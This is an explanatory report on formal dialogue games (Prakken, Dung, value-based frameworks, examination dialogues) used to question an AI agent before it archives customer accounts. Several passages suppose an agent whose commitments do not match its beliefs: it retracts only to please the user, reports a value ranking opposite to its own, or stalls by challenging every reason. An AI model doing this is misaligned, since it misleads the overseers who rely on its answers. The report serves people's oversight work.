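# Dialogue protocols for questioning an AI agent to check its understanding

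## What it means to examine an AI agent by dialogue

A dialogue protocol is a set of rules for who may speak in a conversation, what kinds of questions and statements each party may make, and when the conversation ends. Philosophers and computer scientists developed such protocols well before today's AI systems, to study human argument and to let programs argue with one another. A person can also use one to question an AI agent and find out whether it has understood a task, a subject or a policy.

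An agent here is an AI system that answers questions and may also act, for example by sending email or changing records. Most agents now run on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next and composes its replies from these predictions. Developers train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

Suppose a user at a software company tells an agent to archive the inactive customer accounts. Under the company's policy, which the agent can read, an account is inactive when the customer has neither logged in nor paid anything for twelve months. Archiving locks the customer out, so before the agent starts, the user wants to check that it has understood "inactive". She asks about account A, whose owner last logged in and last paid three years ago. The agent correctly replies that it would archive the account,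 but an agent working from a wrong rule could easily have given the same reply.

| Account | Rule: no login for twelve months | Rule: no payment for twelve months | The company's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: last login and last payment three years ago | archive | archive | archive |
| B: last login fourteen months ago, subscription payment last month | archive | keep | keep |
| C: login last week, last payment two years ago | keep | archive | keep |

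Account A cannot distinguish between the three rules. Account B reveals an agent that looks only at logins, and account C reveals one that looks only at payments. A fixed list of test accounts could do the same, but it would cover only the mistakes its writer thought of. In a dialogue, the user can ask why the agent would keep account B. If the agent replies that the account carries a "premium" tag, she learns of an interpretation that was not in her table, and she can then ask about a paying customer without the tag.

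Asking the agent to recite the policy would not show whether it understands it either. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts and counted how often a model that had defined a concept correctly then failed to use it. These failures were frequent in every model and every domain. Those models are now old, but the pattern persists. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested much newer ones, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on reasoning about invented worlds with altered physical laws. On one task about exponential decay, all fifteen trials failed. Typically the model named the altered law correctly and then calculated with a relation from ordinary physics. An agent could similarly quote the policy and then sort accounts by the usual meaning of "inactive".

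Consistency is a further problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Most of the remaining errors were in reading images, so a text-only job should go better. Still, an agent that works through thousands of similar accounts faces the stricter standard of being right every time.

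Questioning an agent before it acts is one form of oversight, which covers the ways people check what an AI system does and correct it when it goes wrong. Another is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Oversight can also take place after the agent has acted. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) deals with agents that give an account of what they have done. The agent reports, the other party questions it and reaches a judgment, and sanctions or remedies may follow. In the example, such a dialogue could establish why four hundred paying customers lost access, but the user would rather question the agent before that happens.

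### Kinds of dialogue

In 1995 the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted human dialogues into six types by what the participants know at the start, what each wants, and what goals they share. The descriptions below follow *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation* (McBurney and Parsons, 2009), and the examples come from the archiving case.

- In an information-seeking dialogue, one participant asks a question and believes that the other knows the answer. The agent asks the user which database holds the payment records.
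- In an inquiry, the participants work together on a question that none of them can answer alone. Some accounts have no login date at all, and the user and the agent try to reconstruct the dates from old server logs.
- In a persuasion dialogue, one participant tries to bring another to accept a claim that the other does not yet hold. The agent argues that the user should make a backup first, and she doubts that it is worth the time.
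- In a negotiation, the participants bargain over something scarce. Two departments each want the storage space that the archived accounts will free.
- In a deliberation, the participants decide together what to do. The user and her colleagues discuss whether to archive old accounts or delete them.
- In an eristic dialogue, the participants quarrel in order to air grievances, as a substitute for fighting. Sales and support blame each other for last year's lost accounts.

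Real conversations mix these types, and one type can occur inside another. McBurney and Parsons also note that participants' goals may differ from the dialogue's apparent purpose. For example, people sometimes enter a negotiation to delay a deal. Similarly, a user who is short of time may question an agent mainly to feel justified in going ahead, rather than to check its understanding.

The user's check on the archiving agent does not fit well anywhere in the list. She already knows whether account B is inactive, so she is not asking to find out, and she and the agent have nothing to inquire into together. She is also not trying to change the agent's view, at least until she knows what it is. Cogan, Parsons and McBurney (2005) found this gap in *What Kind of Argument Are We Going to Have Today?* by tabulating what each party must believe before a given dialogue makes sense. They noted that,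 on Walton and Krabbe's account, a person who already holds a view on a claim can open only a persuasion dialogue about it. But teachers constantly ask questions they already know the answers to.

Cogan and colleagues therefore described two further types. In a verification dialogue, one party asks whether a claim is true just to find out whether the other believes it. In a query dialogue, the questioner always challenges the answer, because the aim is to learn the argument behind it. The respondent must then state its grounds, and the questioner accepts or challenges each one. A bare "yes" to "Would you keep account B?" completes a verification dialogue, but only a query would reveal the "premium" tag. Cogan and colleagues count a query as failed if the questioner finds the argument unacceptable. They allow that such a failure can be useful, and for someone testing an agent it may be the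 most useful result.

In the same year, Dunne, Doutre and Bench-Capon named the broader class "examination dialogues" in *Discovering Inconsistency through Examination Dialogues*. In these dialogues, one party (the examiner) draws statements and opinions out of another (the respondent) to discover the respondent's position on a topic. The examiner may want to learn what the respondent knows and understands, or to expose an inconsistency in the position. The paper's examples are Socratic teaching, the viva voce (an oral examination), the cross-examination of witnesses and the political interview. The paper also models the exchange mathematically and outlines a way for the examiner to choose what to ask.

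The main difference between examination and ordinary information-seeking is that an examiner wants to learn about the respondent rather than about the world. A wrong reply about account B would misinform a colleague who needed to know about the account, but an examiner learns something about the agent from it. Unlike a persuader, an examiner may not intend to change anyone's mind, and can finish without resolving the disagreement. In practice, these types of dialogue overlap. Dunne and colleagues observe that probing for inconsistency can give a person more confidence in the information they receive, and that exposing an inconsistency is a useful first step in persuasion. A user who finds that the agent looks only at logins will presumably stop examining it and start correcting it.

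*On the formalization Socratic dialogue* contrasts asking for the reasons behind a claim with confronting the speaker with its apparent consequences. Socrates mostly did the latter, and Caminada doubts that these were real questions, since Socrates already had the information. A user might ask an agent that decides which accounts to lock by looking only at logins, "Then you would lock out a customer who paid us last month?" The agent can accept the consequence, give up the rule, or explain why the consequence does not follow.

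An examiner can question an agent without knowing the right answer, unlike the examiners described so far. Walton (2006), in *Examination dialogue*, analysed the questioning of experts, where the examiner usually knows less than the respondent. He described one party questioning another, sometimes critically or even antagonistically, to find out what that party knows, and took trials as a main example. A lawyer who cross-examines a pathologist cannot redo the autopsy, but can ask what the opinion rests on and whether it agrees with what the witness said earlier. Walton saw the same kind of dialogue as central to expert systems, the AI programs that answered questions in specialist fields. Many users of current agents are in the lawyer's position. They can establish that the agent's answers are consistent with each other and have stated grounds, but not that the grounds are true.

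### What counts as understanding

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed examining a machine by dialogue when replying to Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that people already use an oral examination, the viva voce, to discover whether someone really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

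Turing then imagined an examiner questioning the author of a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the author says it would not scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the author replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the author answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Each question builds on the previous answer, so a machine that only played a recording of someone reading a sonnet could not answer them. Turing concluded only that Jefferson could hardly go on calling a machine that answered like this "an easy contrivance", and that nobody needed to solve the mysteries of consciousness before judging it. Language models learn from text that includes a great deal of commentary on Shakespeare, so an examiner today would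 do better with an unpublished poem.

This report defines understanding by performance, in the spirit of Turing. A respondent understands something to the extent that it can answer questions about it, explain it, apply it to new cases, defend it against bad objections and revise its view in response to good ones. Whether such performance justifies any deeper claim is disputed.

For the archiving agent, answering means getting account A right, and explaining means saying what makes an account inactive and why logins alone are not enough. Accounts B and C test application. To test defence, the user can object that the owner of account B has not logged in for fourteen months, so the account must be inactive. The agent should keep its answer and point to last month's payment. To test revision, she needs a sound objection. For example, if the agent proposes to keep an account because money moved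 on it in the spring, she can point out that the money was a refund from the company and the customer paid nothing. The agent should then change its answer.

An agent that always agrees would pass the last of these tests and fail the one before it, and a stubborn agent would do the reverse, so an examiner needs both. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, cite a related point from Walton and Krabbe that dialogue is equally pointless with a speaker who keeps hedging and with one who never retracts. Teachers apply much the same standard to students. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, consider that students demonstrate understanding when they can reason through a follow-up question, defend a particular decision and shift when challenged.

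### Who tests whom

Ipeirotis and Rizakos wrote about an AI system that examines people, and much of the literature on AI and oral examination is also about such systems. The vocabulary is the same whether a person tests the agent, the agent tests a person, or each tests the other, so a reader has to check each time who is testing whom.

Work in which the agent tests the person has a practical motive. Ipeirotis and Rizakos had students at New York University who handed in polished analyses but could not explain a single decision in them, so they built a voice system that examined 73 students over two terms. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) similarly proposes that a language model read a student's essay and ask about it, one question at a time. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) also focuses on the person, but without an exam. Its agent builds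 a model of its user from the arguments they exchange.

Some of this also applies when a program examines a person. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) ran typed exams in which students got full credit for a point only if they produced it without specific prompting. A student who described the set-up of the Turing test after a general question met the criterion, while one who had to be asked who takes part met it only partially. The examiner was split into two parts, and the part that talked to the student had no access to the reference answers, so it could not give them away. Even so, a review of the transcripts showed that the grading needed work to ensure that it credited only the students' own ideas. A person examining an agent has no such safeguard and can give away the answer in the question. If the examiner asks, "You do know that paying customers count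 as active?", the agent's agreement is very little evidence that it already knew this.

Challen and Zilles tried out their system on language models playing students. A model told to play an ignorant student might still show real knowledge of the Turing test, since it had learned about it in training. To control what each simulated student knew, Challen and Zilles had to invent a topic, an ecology method called the Korvath Procedure. The user with the archiving job faces a milder version of this problem. Any language model has learned the ordinary meaning of "inactive", so an answer that fits both that meaning and the company's policy doesn't show which one the agent used. Her best questions are about accounts that are inactive under one definition but not the other.

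Fewer studies make the AI system the respondent, and in those the examiner is often another AI system. Henselmans and colleagues put 200 moral dilemmas to nine models. One model then identified the type of argument in each response and asked the critical questions for that type, and two models scored the replies. The respondents' defences of their reasoning scored well above the minimum on every criterion. This is evidence that current models can keep defending their reasoning under structured questioning. It is weaker evidence about the archiving agent, because the dilemmas deliberately had no clearly preferred answer, whereas the agent can get the definition of "inactive" wrong.

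The agent and the user can also test each other in one conversation. The agent might ask the user whether a free trial counts as a payment. If it lacks the answer, it is seeking information, but if it asks because her instruction and the written policy seem to conflict, it is examining her, and she may discover that she had not thought the instruction through. Cogan and colleagues describe a similar exchange, called mutual query, but in it the two parties build a single argument that both can accept, and neither is trying to find out how well the other understands.

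## The rules of a dialogue game

A dialogue game has rules for keeping track of what the agent has committed itself to, which of the user's objections it has answered and where it has backed down. The user with the archiving job might find these things hard to work out after an ordinary chat with the agent about the accounts on its list.

In *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, Prakken (2006) reviewed several such games and described their parts. Each game has two languages. The topic language contains the statements that the parties argue about, such as "account 17 paid an invoice last week". The communication language contains the moves they can make with a statement, such as claiming it, asking why it is true or taking it back. A logic determines which statements follow from others. Some games also have a context, a fixed body of knowledge that neither party may dispute. The written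 archiving policy could serve as the context.

The protocol is a function that takes the dialogue so far and returns the set of legal next moves. Its reply rules specify which moves can answer which. For example, a party who is asked "Is it the case that p?" may have to answer "p", "not p" or "I'm not sure". Turn-taking rules determine who speaks next, and the dialogue ends when no legal move remains. Effect rules specify how each move changes the commitment stores, which are public lists of the statements each speaker has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. Outcome rules determine who wins and who loses a persuasion dialogue, or how the goods are divided in a negotiation.

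Scholars played such games in the Middle Ages. In an obligation game, common in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, an opponent put forward statements one at a time, and a respondent had to concede, deny or doubt each one. Dutilh Novaes (2005), in *Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance*, explains that the respondent lost by conceding a contradictory set of statements and won by staying consistent until time ran out. The modern study probably began with the philosopher Charles Hamblin's book *Fallacies* in 1970 and his paper on mathematical models of dialogue in 1971. The question rule above is one of his. Mackenzie (2011), in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*, recalls from Hamblin's seminar that the real aim was to understand logic through dialogue, with the fallacies as a starting point. Mackenzie's own game, DC, followed in 1979. Moore and Hobbes,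 in *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories*, later proposed it as a model for conversations between people and computers. From the early 1990s, researchers in AI and law and in multi-agent systems designed games for their own purposes. Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, built a system around explicit replies. In recent software, language models play by its rules.

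### Attacks and surrenders

Prakken's system has two parties, a proponent who defends a claim and an opponent who doubts it. In the archiving case, the agent is the proponent. Every move after the first must reply to an earlier move by the other party, either attacking it or surrendering to it. In the table below, p and q stand for statements and S for a set of statements that a speaker gives as reasons.

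| Move | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim p | why p | concede p | adds p |
| why p | p since S | retract p | none |
| p since S | why q, where q is one of the reasons in S; a counterargument that defeats the argument | concede q, where q is one of the reasons in S; concede p | adds p and every reason in S |
| concede p | none | none | adds p |
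| retract p | none | none | removes p |

If C is the speaker's store before the move, the store afterwards is C ∪ {p} for a claim or concession of p, C ∖ {p} for a retraction of p, and C ∪ S ∪ {p} for an argument with reasons S and conclusion p. The other party's store does not change. Some systems add only an argument's reasons to the store, not its conclusion.

A participant can counter an argument by arguing for the opposite conclusion (a rebuttal), denying one of the reasons, or accepting the reasons but arguing that they do not support the conclusion in this case (an undercutter). Whether the counterargument succeeds may also depend on how strong the two arguments are.

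Anyone can work out who is ahead at any moment from the recorded attacks and surrenders. Prakken gives the opening move and every later attack a status, either *in* or *out*. A move is in if the other party has surrendered to it, or if every attack on it is out. Otherwise it is out. A move that nobody has answered is therefore in. The proponent is ahead while the opening move is in, and otherwise the opponent is. A party can concede one reason in an argument and challenge the next, because conceding a single reason does not surrender the whole argument.

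Prakken describes looser and stricter protocols on this basis. In the loosest, both parties may speak whenever they like and reply to any earlier move. In the strictest, the turn belongs to whoever is currently losing, and each reply must be relevant. An attack is relevant if it changes the status of the opening claim, and a surrender is relevant if an attack in its place would have changed it. Under these strict rules, a turn consists of any number of surrenders followed by at most one attack.

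In theory, the dialogue ends when the party whose turn it is has no legal move. But people can nearly always find another reason or challenge, so Prakken expects most real dialogues to end by agreement or an outside decision. So it helps to know who is ahead at every stage.

The same framework allows other moves. For instance, *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (Arioua and Croitoru, 2015) replaces claims and challenges with requests for an explanation and attempts to give one.

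### The dispute over account 17

Suppose the agent wants to archive account 17 because nobody has logged in for a year. The user has seen that the account paid an invoice last week. The table below follows their dispute under the strict protocol, with these abbreviations:

- *archive*: the agent should archive account 17
- *keep*: the agent should not archive account 17
- *no login*: nobody has logged in to account 17 for a year
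- *paid*: account 17 paid an invoice last week
- *automatic*: last week's payment was automatic
- *exempt*: automatic payments do not count as activity
- *no bearing*: last week's payment is no reason to keep account 17

| Turn | Moves | Agent's store afterwards | User's store afterwards | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent claims *archive*. | archive | empty | agent |
| 2 | The user asks why *archive*. | archive | empty | user |
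| 3 | The agent argues *archive* since *no login*. | archive, no login | empty | agent |
| 4 | The user concedes *no login* and argues *keep* since *paid*. | archive, no login | no login, paid, keep | user |
| 5 | The agent concedes *paid* and argues *no bearing* since *automatic* and *exempt*. | archive, no login, paid, automatic, exempt, no bearing | no login, paid, keep | agent |
| 6 | The user concedes *automatic* and asks why *exempt*. | archive, no login, paid, automatic, exempt, no bearing | no login, paid, keep, automatic | user |
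| 7 | The agent retracts *exempt* and then *archive*. | no login, paid, automatic, no bearing | no login, paid, keep, automatic | user |

Prakken's system requires complete arguments, so the reasons in turns 3 and 4 must also include a general rule, such as "an account without a login for a year normally goes into the archive". The table omits these rules to save space but includes the one in turn 5 because the user challenges it.

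The user's argument in turn 4 is a rebuttal. The agent's answer in turn 5 is an undercutter, because it accepts that the payment happened but denies that it matters. If the user stopped there, the agent would be ahead and a paying customer might lose access. In turn 6 the user accepts that the payment was automatic and asks the agent for grounds for the rule behind its argument. The company's policy counts any payment, so the agent has no grounds and retracts the rule. It is then still behind and keeps the turn. It could try a different argument for archiving the account, but it has none, so it retracts the claim as well.

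*No bearing* remains in the agent's store at the end, although the agent has withdrawn one of the two reasons for it. The reply table lets a speaker retract a statement only after the other party asks "why", which can be asked about a claim or a reason but not about the conclusion of an argument. Prakken acknowledges this kind of tension between a reply, which affects one branch of the dialogue, and a store, which covers all of it. An examiner should therefore read the moves as well as the final stores, or she could mistake a leftover statement for a considered view.

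The user wins this dispute, but the most important information for her came up in turn 5, while she was losing. The agent had been applying an exemption for automatic payments that the policy does not contain. This mistake probably affects many accounts besides number 17, and she would have missed it if the agent had conceded at turn 4.

### The same dispute as a graph

A dispute can also be drawn as a graph that shows only the arguments and which of them attack which. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced this method. An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs (X, Y), each meaning that argument X attacks argument Y. Dung deliberately ignored what the arguments contain, so whether an argument is acceptable depends only on the pattern of attacks.

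The dispute over account 17 contains three arguments:

- L: archive the account, since nobody has logged in for a year.
- P: keep the account, since it paid an invoice last week.
- R: the payment has no bearing, since it was automatic and automatic payments do not count.

P attacks L, and R attacks P:

**R → P → L**

L does not attack P in return, because under the policy a recent payment keeps an account active no matter how long ago the last login was.

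Dung defines a set of arguments as attacking an argument if any of its members does. A set is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set S defends an argument X if S attacks every argument that attacks X, and Dung then calls X acceptable with respect to S. {L, P} is not conflict-free, because P attacks L. {R, L} is conflict-free, and R defends L by attacking P.

The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The procedure for finding it starts from the empty set and applies F repeatedly until the set stops changing. The first step collects the arguments that nothing attacks, since these need no defence. Each later step adds the arguments that the enlarged set now defends. The procedure always stops for a finite framework.

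With all three arguments, the computation goes as follows:

- F(∅) = {R}, since nothing attacks R.
- F({R}) = {R, L}, since R defends L against P.
- F({R, L}) = {R, L}, so the grounded extension is {R, L}.

Without R, it is shorter:

- F(∅) = {P}, since nothing now attacks P.
- F({P}) = {P}, so the grounded extension is {P}.

The last argument, R, changes the cautious conclusion from keeping the account to archiving it. Dung summed up this principle with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best".

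The result also depends on the direction of the attacks. Suppose the policy had not ranked payments above logins, so that L and P attacked each other. Without R, F(∅) would be empty because each argument has an attacker. The grounded extension would be empty too, and the user would have no basis for either decision. Adding R would break the tie in favour of L. Dung's opening example has the same structure. Two people from warring countries each blame the other's government for blocking negotiations by refusing recognition, until one of them adds that the other's is a terrorist government.

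Dung also defined less cautious solutions. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members, and a preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of a larger one. When L and P attack each other and R is absent, {L} and {P} are both preferred extensions, so a reasoner may pick either. For an irreversible job, the empty grounded extension seems the better guide because it accepts neither argument, which gives the user a reason to find out more first. Value-based frameworks add the rule that an attack fails if the argument under attack serves a more important value.

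The graph cannot represent the user's question in turn 6, because "why" is not an argument. Prakken connects the graph to the dialogue by counting only arguments that their speakers still defend. An argument drops out if its speaker has retracted part of it or has not answered a challenge to one of its reasons. R drops out in turn 6, so the user is back to the graph without R.

Prakken proved that the two methods agree if the dialogue is finite and contains no surrenders, and if the parties have made every counterargument that the statements so far allow. The proponent is then ahead exactly when the grounded extension, computed from the reasons still defended, contains an argument for the claim. The theorem doesn't cover the account 17 dispute, which contains concessions, but the two methods still give the same answer from the third turn on.

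Neither method checks whether a reason is true. R was wrong about the policy from the start, but it still put L into the grounded extension until the user questioned R. An examiner who relies on the computation has to make sure someone has challenged the doubtful reasons.

### A commitment is not a belief

After turn 5, the agent's store contains the statement that automatic payments do not count. Anyone with the transcript can verify that the agent put it there, but the agent may not believe it, in whatever sense a language model believes things. Hamblin wrote that a speaker's store "need not correspond with his real beliefs" (quoted in McBurney and Parsons). Prakken gives the example of a defendant who maintains their innocence in court while knowing that they are guilty.

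Medieval respondents even defended statements that both sides knew to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* gives the example of a respondent who accepts, for the sake of the game, that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania. The opponent then proposes that Atlanta is south of the Mason-Dixon Line, Pennsylvania's southern border. The respondent concedes this because it is true and doesn't conflict with anything accepted so far, and must then also concede that the capital of Pennsylvania is south of the line. Someone can show skill in logic by playing this game perfectly without believing the false conclusions they concede.

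Because commitments are public, an examiner can check from the transcript whether each move was legal and whether the agent contradicted itself. A colleague who was not there can do the same. Neither has to look inside the agent, and it makes no difference who built it or how it works.

Some games have rules about beliefs. Researchers in Toulouse and Liverpool designed protocols in which each program has a database of beliefs and an "attitude" that limits what it may assert. A confident program may assert anything it can construct an argument for, while a careful one may do so only if it cannot construct a stronger counterargument. These rules let the researchers prove more about how dialogues will turn out, but an examiner can enforce them only if she can read the database, and a language model has no such list of beliefs. McBurney and Parsons doubt that anyone can verify an agent's internal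 state at all, since a clever enough agent can simulate whatever state the rules require.

However, a commitment is weak evidence of what the agent will do. The agent retracted its exemption in turn 7, but it may have done so only because the user seemed displeased. It could still archive the next account with automatic payments. To find out, the user has to ask about such an account without mentioning the exemption, or look at what the agent proposes to do with it.

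The evidence is weaker still if statements can enter a party's store without that party doing anything. In Mackenzie's DC, a statement enters both parties' stores, and the hearer has to object to remove it. Yuan, Moore and Grierson tested DC in *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"* (2003) by having two programs, Simon and Chris, debate capital punishment with randomly chosen moves. In one debate, Simon stated that capital punishment is acceptable, and Chris replied that it is not. Chris's store then contained both statements, so the rules allowed Simon to demand that Chris resolve the contradiction. Yuan and colleagues classed this as a straw man, an attack on a position that the other party does not hold. In four debates, they judged 19 of 258 legal moves fallacious. They also found that the program's referee had ruled wrongly in 24 of 35 cases,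 for example by forbidding a party to answer a question with a statement already in both stores.

If the user kept the agent's store in this way, her objection that account 17 should stay would appear there as the agent's own view. She could then accuse the agent of a contradiction she had created. Prakken's rule is safer for an examination because a statement enters the agent's store only when the agent asserts or concedes it.

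### What a party may say and what it should say

A strategy determines which of the moves allowed by the protocol a party makes. Prakken defines a party's strategy as a function that selects one move for every legal dialogue in which it is that party's turn. In turn 4 the protocol allowed the user to ask for evidence that nobody had logged in, accept the agent's claim, or argue from the payment, but it did not specify which of these she should choose.

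The examiner's best move depends on whether she wants to win the dispute or test the agent's understanding. Citing the payment was a good move for winning, but it also told the agent what it had overlooked. She could instead have challenged the general rule behind turn 3 and asked why a year without logins is enough. An agent that understood the policy might then have brought up payments without being prompted. Prakken's notion of winning does not capture the value of such a challenge, because an examiner can learn a great deal from a dispute she loses.

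Under Prakken's rules, a party such as the agent can avoid losing for a long time by challenging every reason the other gives, then the reason for that reason, and so on. Prakken mentions two remedies. One is to fix a context that nobody may dispute, in which the user could include the written policy and the payment records. The other is to bring in a third party who can shift the burden of proof, so that whoever challenges a statement must argue against it. An agent could also keep producing new arguments until the user gives up. A program can easily keep this up, so the user should not treat having the last word as a sign of understanding.

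The order of questions is also a matter of strategy, because it can change the answers. Suppose the medieval opponent first proposes that the capital of Pennsylvania lies south of the Mason-Dixon Line. Nothing so far settles this, so under the rules of the fourteenth-century logician Walter Burley, the respondent answers from actual knowledge and denies it. The respondent must then also deny that Atlanta lies south of the line. When the two statements came in the opposite order, the respondent conceded both.

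Another logician, Roger Swyneshed, removed this effect by having the respondent ignore earlier answers and consider only the statement accepted at the start. But his respondents sometimes had to concede three statements that could not all be true. Similarly, if an examiner asks an AI agent all her questions in one conversation, an early mistake can shape its later answers. She can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each question, but then she no longer tests whether the agent can keep its answers consistent.

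Prakken considers a rule that forbids any move that would leave the speaker's commitments inconsistent. This may help two parties who want to settle a dispute, but it would not suit an examination, because software that enforced it would block the contradictions that the user is looking for. DC suits an examiner better because it lets a party contradict itself and lets the other party demand a resolution.

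Prakken's reply rules also exclude a common way of reaching such a contradiction. In one of his examples, a witness says that the suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, and then whether the day fell in the summer holiday. The witness says yes to both, and the prosecutor only then asks whether all students are away in the summer. The first two questions neither attack the alibi nor surrender to it, so the reply table doesn't include them. DC allows them because it has a separate question move that doesn't have to reply to anything. But it also allows a party to change the subject at every turn, and Prakken considers its dialogues rather unfocused.

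## Questions that expose inconsistency or breach of policy

In the alibi example, each of the witness's answers sounds harmless until the prosecutor puts them together. Dunne and colleagues turned this kind of questioning into a game. The examiner argues for no position of her own and collects the respondent's views one at a time until she can prove them inconsistent or infer a view that the respondent refused to give. Dunne and colleagues were interested mostly in contradictions in what the respondent considers important, so the game needs a way to represent values.

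### Arguments and the values behind them

*Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2002) added values to Dung's argument graphs because people can disagree without either being mistaken. In one of its examples, one person wants to raise income tax to promote equality, and another objects that enterprise deserves a reward. Each can accept that the other's argument is sound and still not give way, because they rank equality and enterprise differently.

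A value-based framework ⟨X, A, V, η⟩ consists of the arguments X and attacks A of a Dung graph, a set of values V, and a function η that assigns one value to each argument. A ranking of the values is called an audience, after the people an argument has to persuade. For a given audience, an attack succeeds unless the attacked argument's value ranks above the attacker's. Attacks between arguments with the same value therefore always succeed.

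Once the ranking is complete, removing the failed attacks leaves an ordinary Dung graph. Dunne and Bench-Capon (2004) note in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems* that, if no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value, this graph has exactly one preferred extension, which is never empty. It can be found in time proportional to the number of arguments and attacks. Under that condition, each complete ranking gives a single correct answer to the question of which arguments to accept.

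An argument is objectively acceptable if it belongs to the preferred extension under every ranking, subjectively acceptable if it belongs under only some rankings, and indefensible if it belongs under none. An examiner who doesn't know the respondent's ranking can still recognise a wrong answer about an objectively acceptable or indefensible argument.

### The moves of the examination

The examiner and the respondent take turns, starting with the examiner. In the table, p is an argument and S a set of arguments.

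| Move | Who makes it | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASK(p) | examiner | she has not asked about p before | the respondent must reply |
| ACCEPT(p) | respondent | reply to ASK(p) | it agrees with p |
| DENY(p) | respondent | reply to ASK(p) | it does not agree with p |
| NO-COMMENT(p) | respondent | reply to ASK(p) | it gives no view of p |
| FOUND(p, ACCEPT) or FOUND(p, DENY) | examiner | the respondent gave no view of p, and she can prove what its view must be | she wins |
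| RESOLVE(S) | examiner | the respondent gave a view of everything in S, and she can prove that at least one of these replies is wrong | she wins |
| CONCEDE | examiner | she can prove neither | the respondent wins |

The examination takes at most 2|X| + 1 moves: a question and a reply for each argument in X, and one move to end it. The FOUND move is there because a respondent could otherwise evade questions by saying nothing. With this move, silence protects the respondent only if the other replies don't reveal the answer.

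Dunne and colleagues illustrate the game with three abstract arguments, x, y and z. Part of an ethical dilemma that Dunne and Bench-Capon discuss has the same structure. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will die unless he breaks into the house of Carla, another diabetic, and takes hers.

- x: Hal must not take the insulin, because it is Carla's property.
- y: Hal may take the insulin, because otherwise he will die.
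- z: Hal must replace the insulin once the emergency is over.

Argument x attacks y because x forbids what y permits. Argument z attacks x because it offers a way to take the insulin and still respect Carla's property. Argument y attacks z on the grounds that Hal would be right to save his life even if he could never replace the insulin, so he has no strict duty to replace it. Arguments x and z promote property (value A), and y promotes life (value B).

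**x → y → z → x**

| | Property above life (A over B) | Life above property (B over A) |
|---|---|---|
| x attacks y | succeeds | fails |
| y attacks z | fails | succeeds |
| z attacks x | succeeds | succeeds |
| Preferred extension | {y, z} | {x, y} |

If property ranks above life, y's attack on z fails, and since nothing else attacks z, it is acceptable. Argument z then defeats x, the only argument attacking y, so y is acceptable too. If life ranks above property, x's attack on y fails and y is acceptable. Argument y then defeats z, the only argument attacking x, so x is acceptable too. Accepting both x and y, which may look odd, means that Carla's property deserves respect and that Hal's need is more important.

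Argument y is in the extension both times, so it is objectively acceptable. Bench-Capon proved that in any circle of three arguments with two values, the argument whose value differs from the other two is objectively acceptable.

Suppose an examiner questions an AI agent about Hal. If the agent denies y, she plays RESOLVE({y}) and wins. If it declines to comment on y, she wins with FOUND(y, ACCEPT). If it accepts y, the result depends on what it says about x and z.

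| | ACCEPT(z) | DENY(z) | NO-COMMENT(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEPT(x) | examiner wins: RESOLVE({x, z}) | agent wins | examiner wins: FOUND(z, DENY) |
| DENY(x) | agent wins | examiner wins: RESOLVE({x, z}) | examiner wins: FOUND(z, ACCEPT) |
| NO-COMMENT(x) | examiner wins: FOUND(x, DENY) | examiner wins: FOUND(x, ACCEPT) | agent wins |

The agent wins if it accepts one of x and z and denies the other, since each combination fits one of the rankings. But its replies may not reflect its own ranking. An agent that ranks property above life should deny x and accept z. If it instead accepts x and denies z, it reports the opposite ranking, and the examiner cannot detect this from the replies. She would have to see what the agent does when life and property conflict.

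The examiner can also win when the agent hasn't contradicted itself. The proof that y is acceptable assumes that the agent ranks one value above the other. In Bench-Capon's framework, an attack also succeeds when neither value is preferred. An agent with no ranking would therefore face three successful attacks in a circle and could accept nothing, so its denial of y would be honest. The game also assumes that both parties use the same graph. An agent might deny y because it thinks that a starving or dying person's need never justifies theft, and so treats x as stronger than the graph allows. The examiner still learns something about the agent in both cases, and she can tell these cases apart by asking it about each attack separately.

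### Asking for the defence

When the agent accepts y, the examiner learns nothing about its ranking, because both rankings require this answer. In *Asking the Right Question*, Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2008) looked for questions that a respondent cannot answer without revealing its ranking. They suggest asking how the respondent defends an argument that it has to accept anyway.

In Hal's case, the examiner could ask, "Why may Hal take the insulin when it belongs to Carla?" The agent might answer that Hal will replace it. This defence uses argument z against argument x, and z is acceptable only if property ranks above life. The agent might instead answer that Hal's life matters more than Carla's property, which states the opposite ranking.

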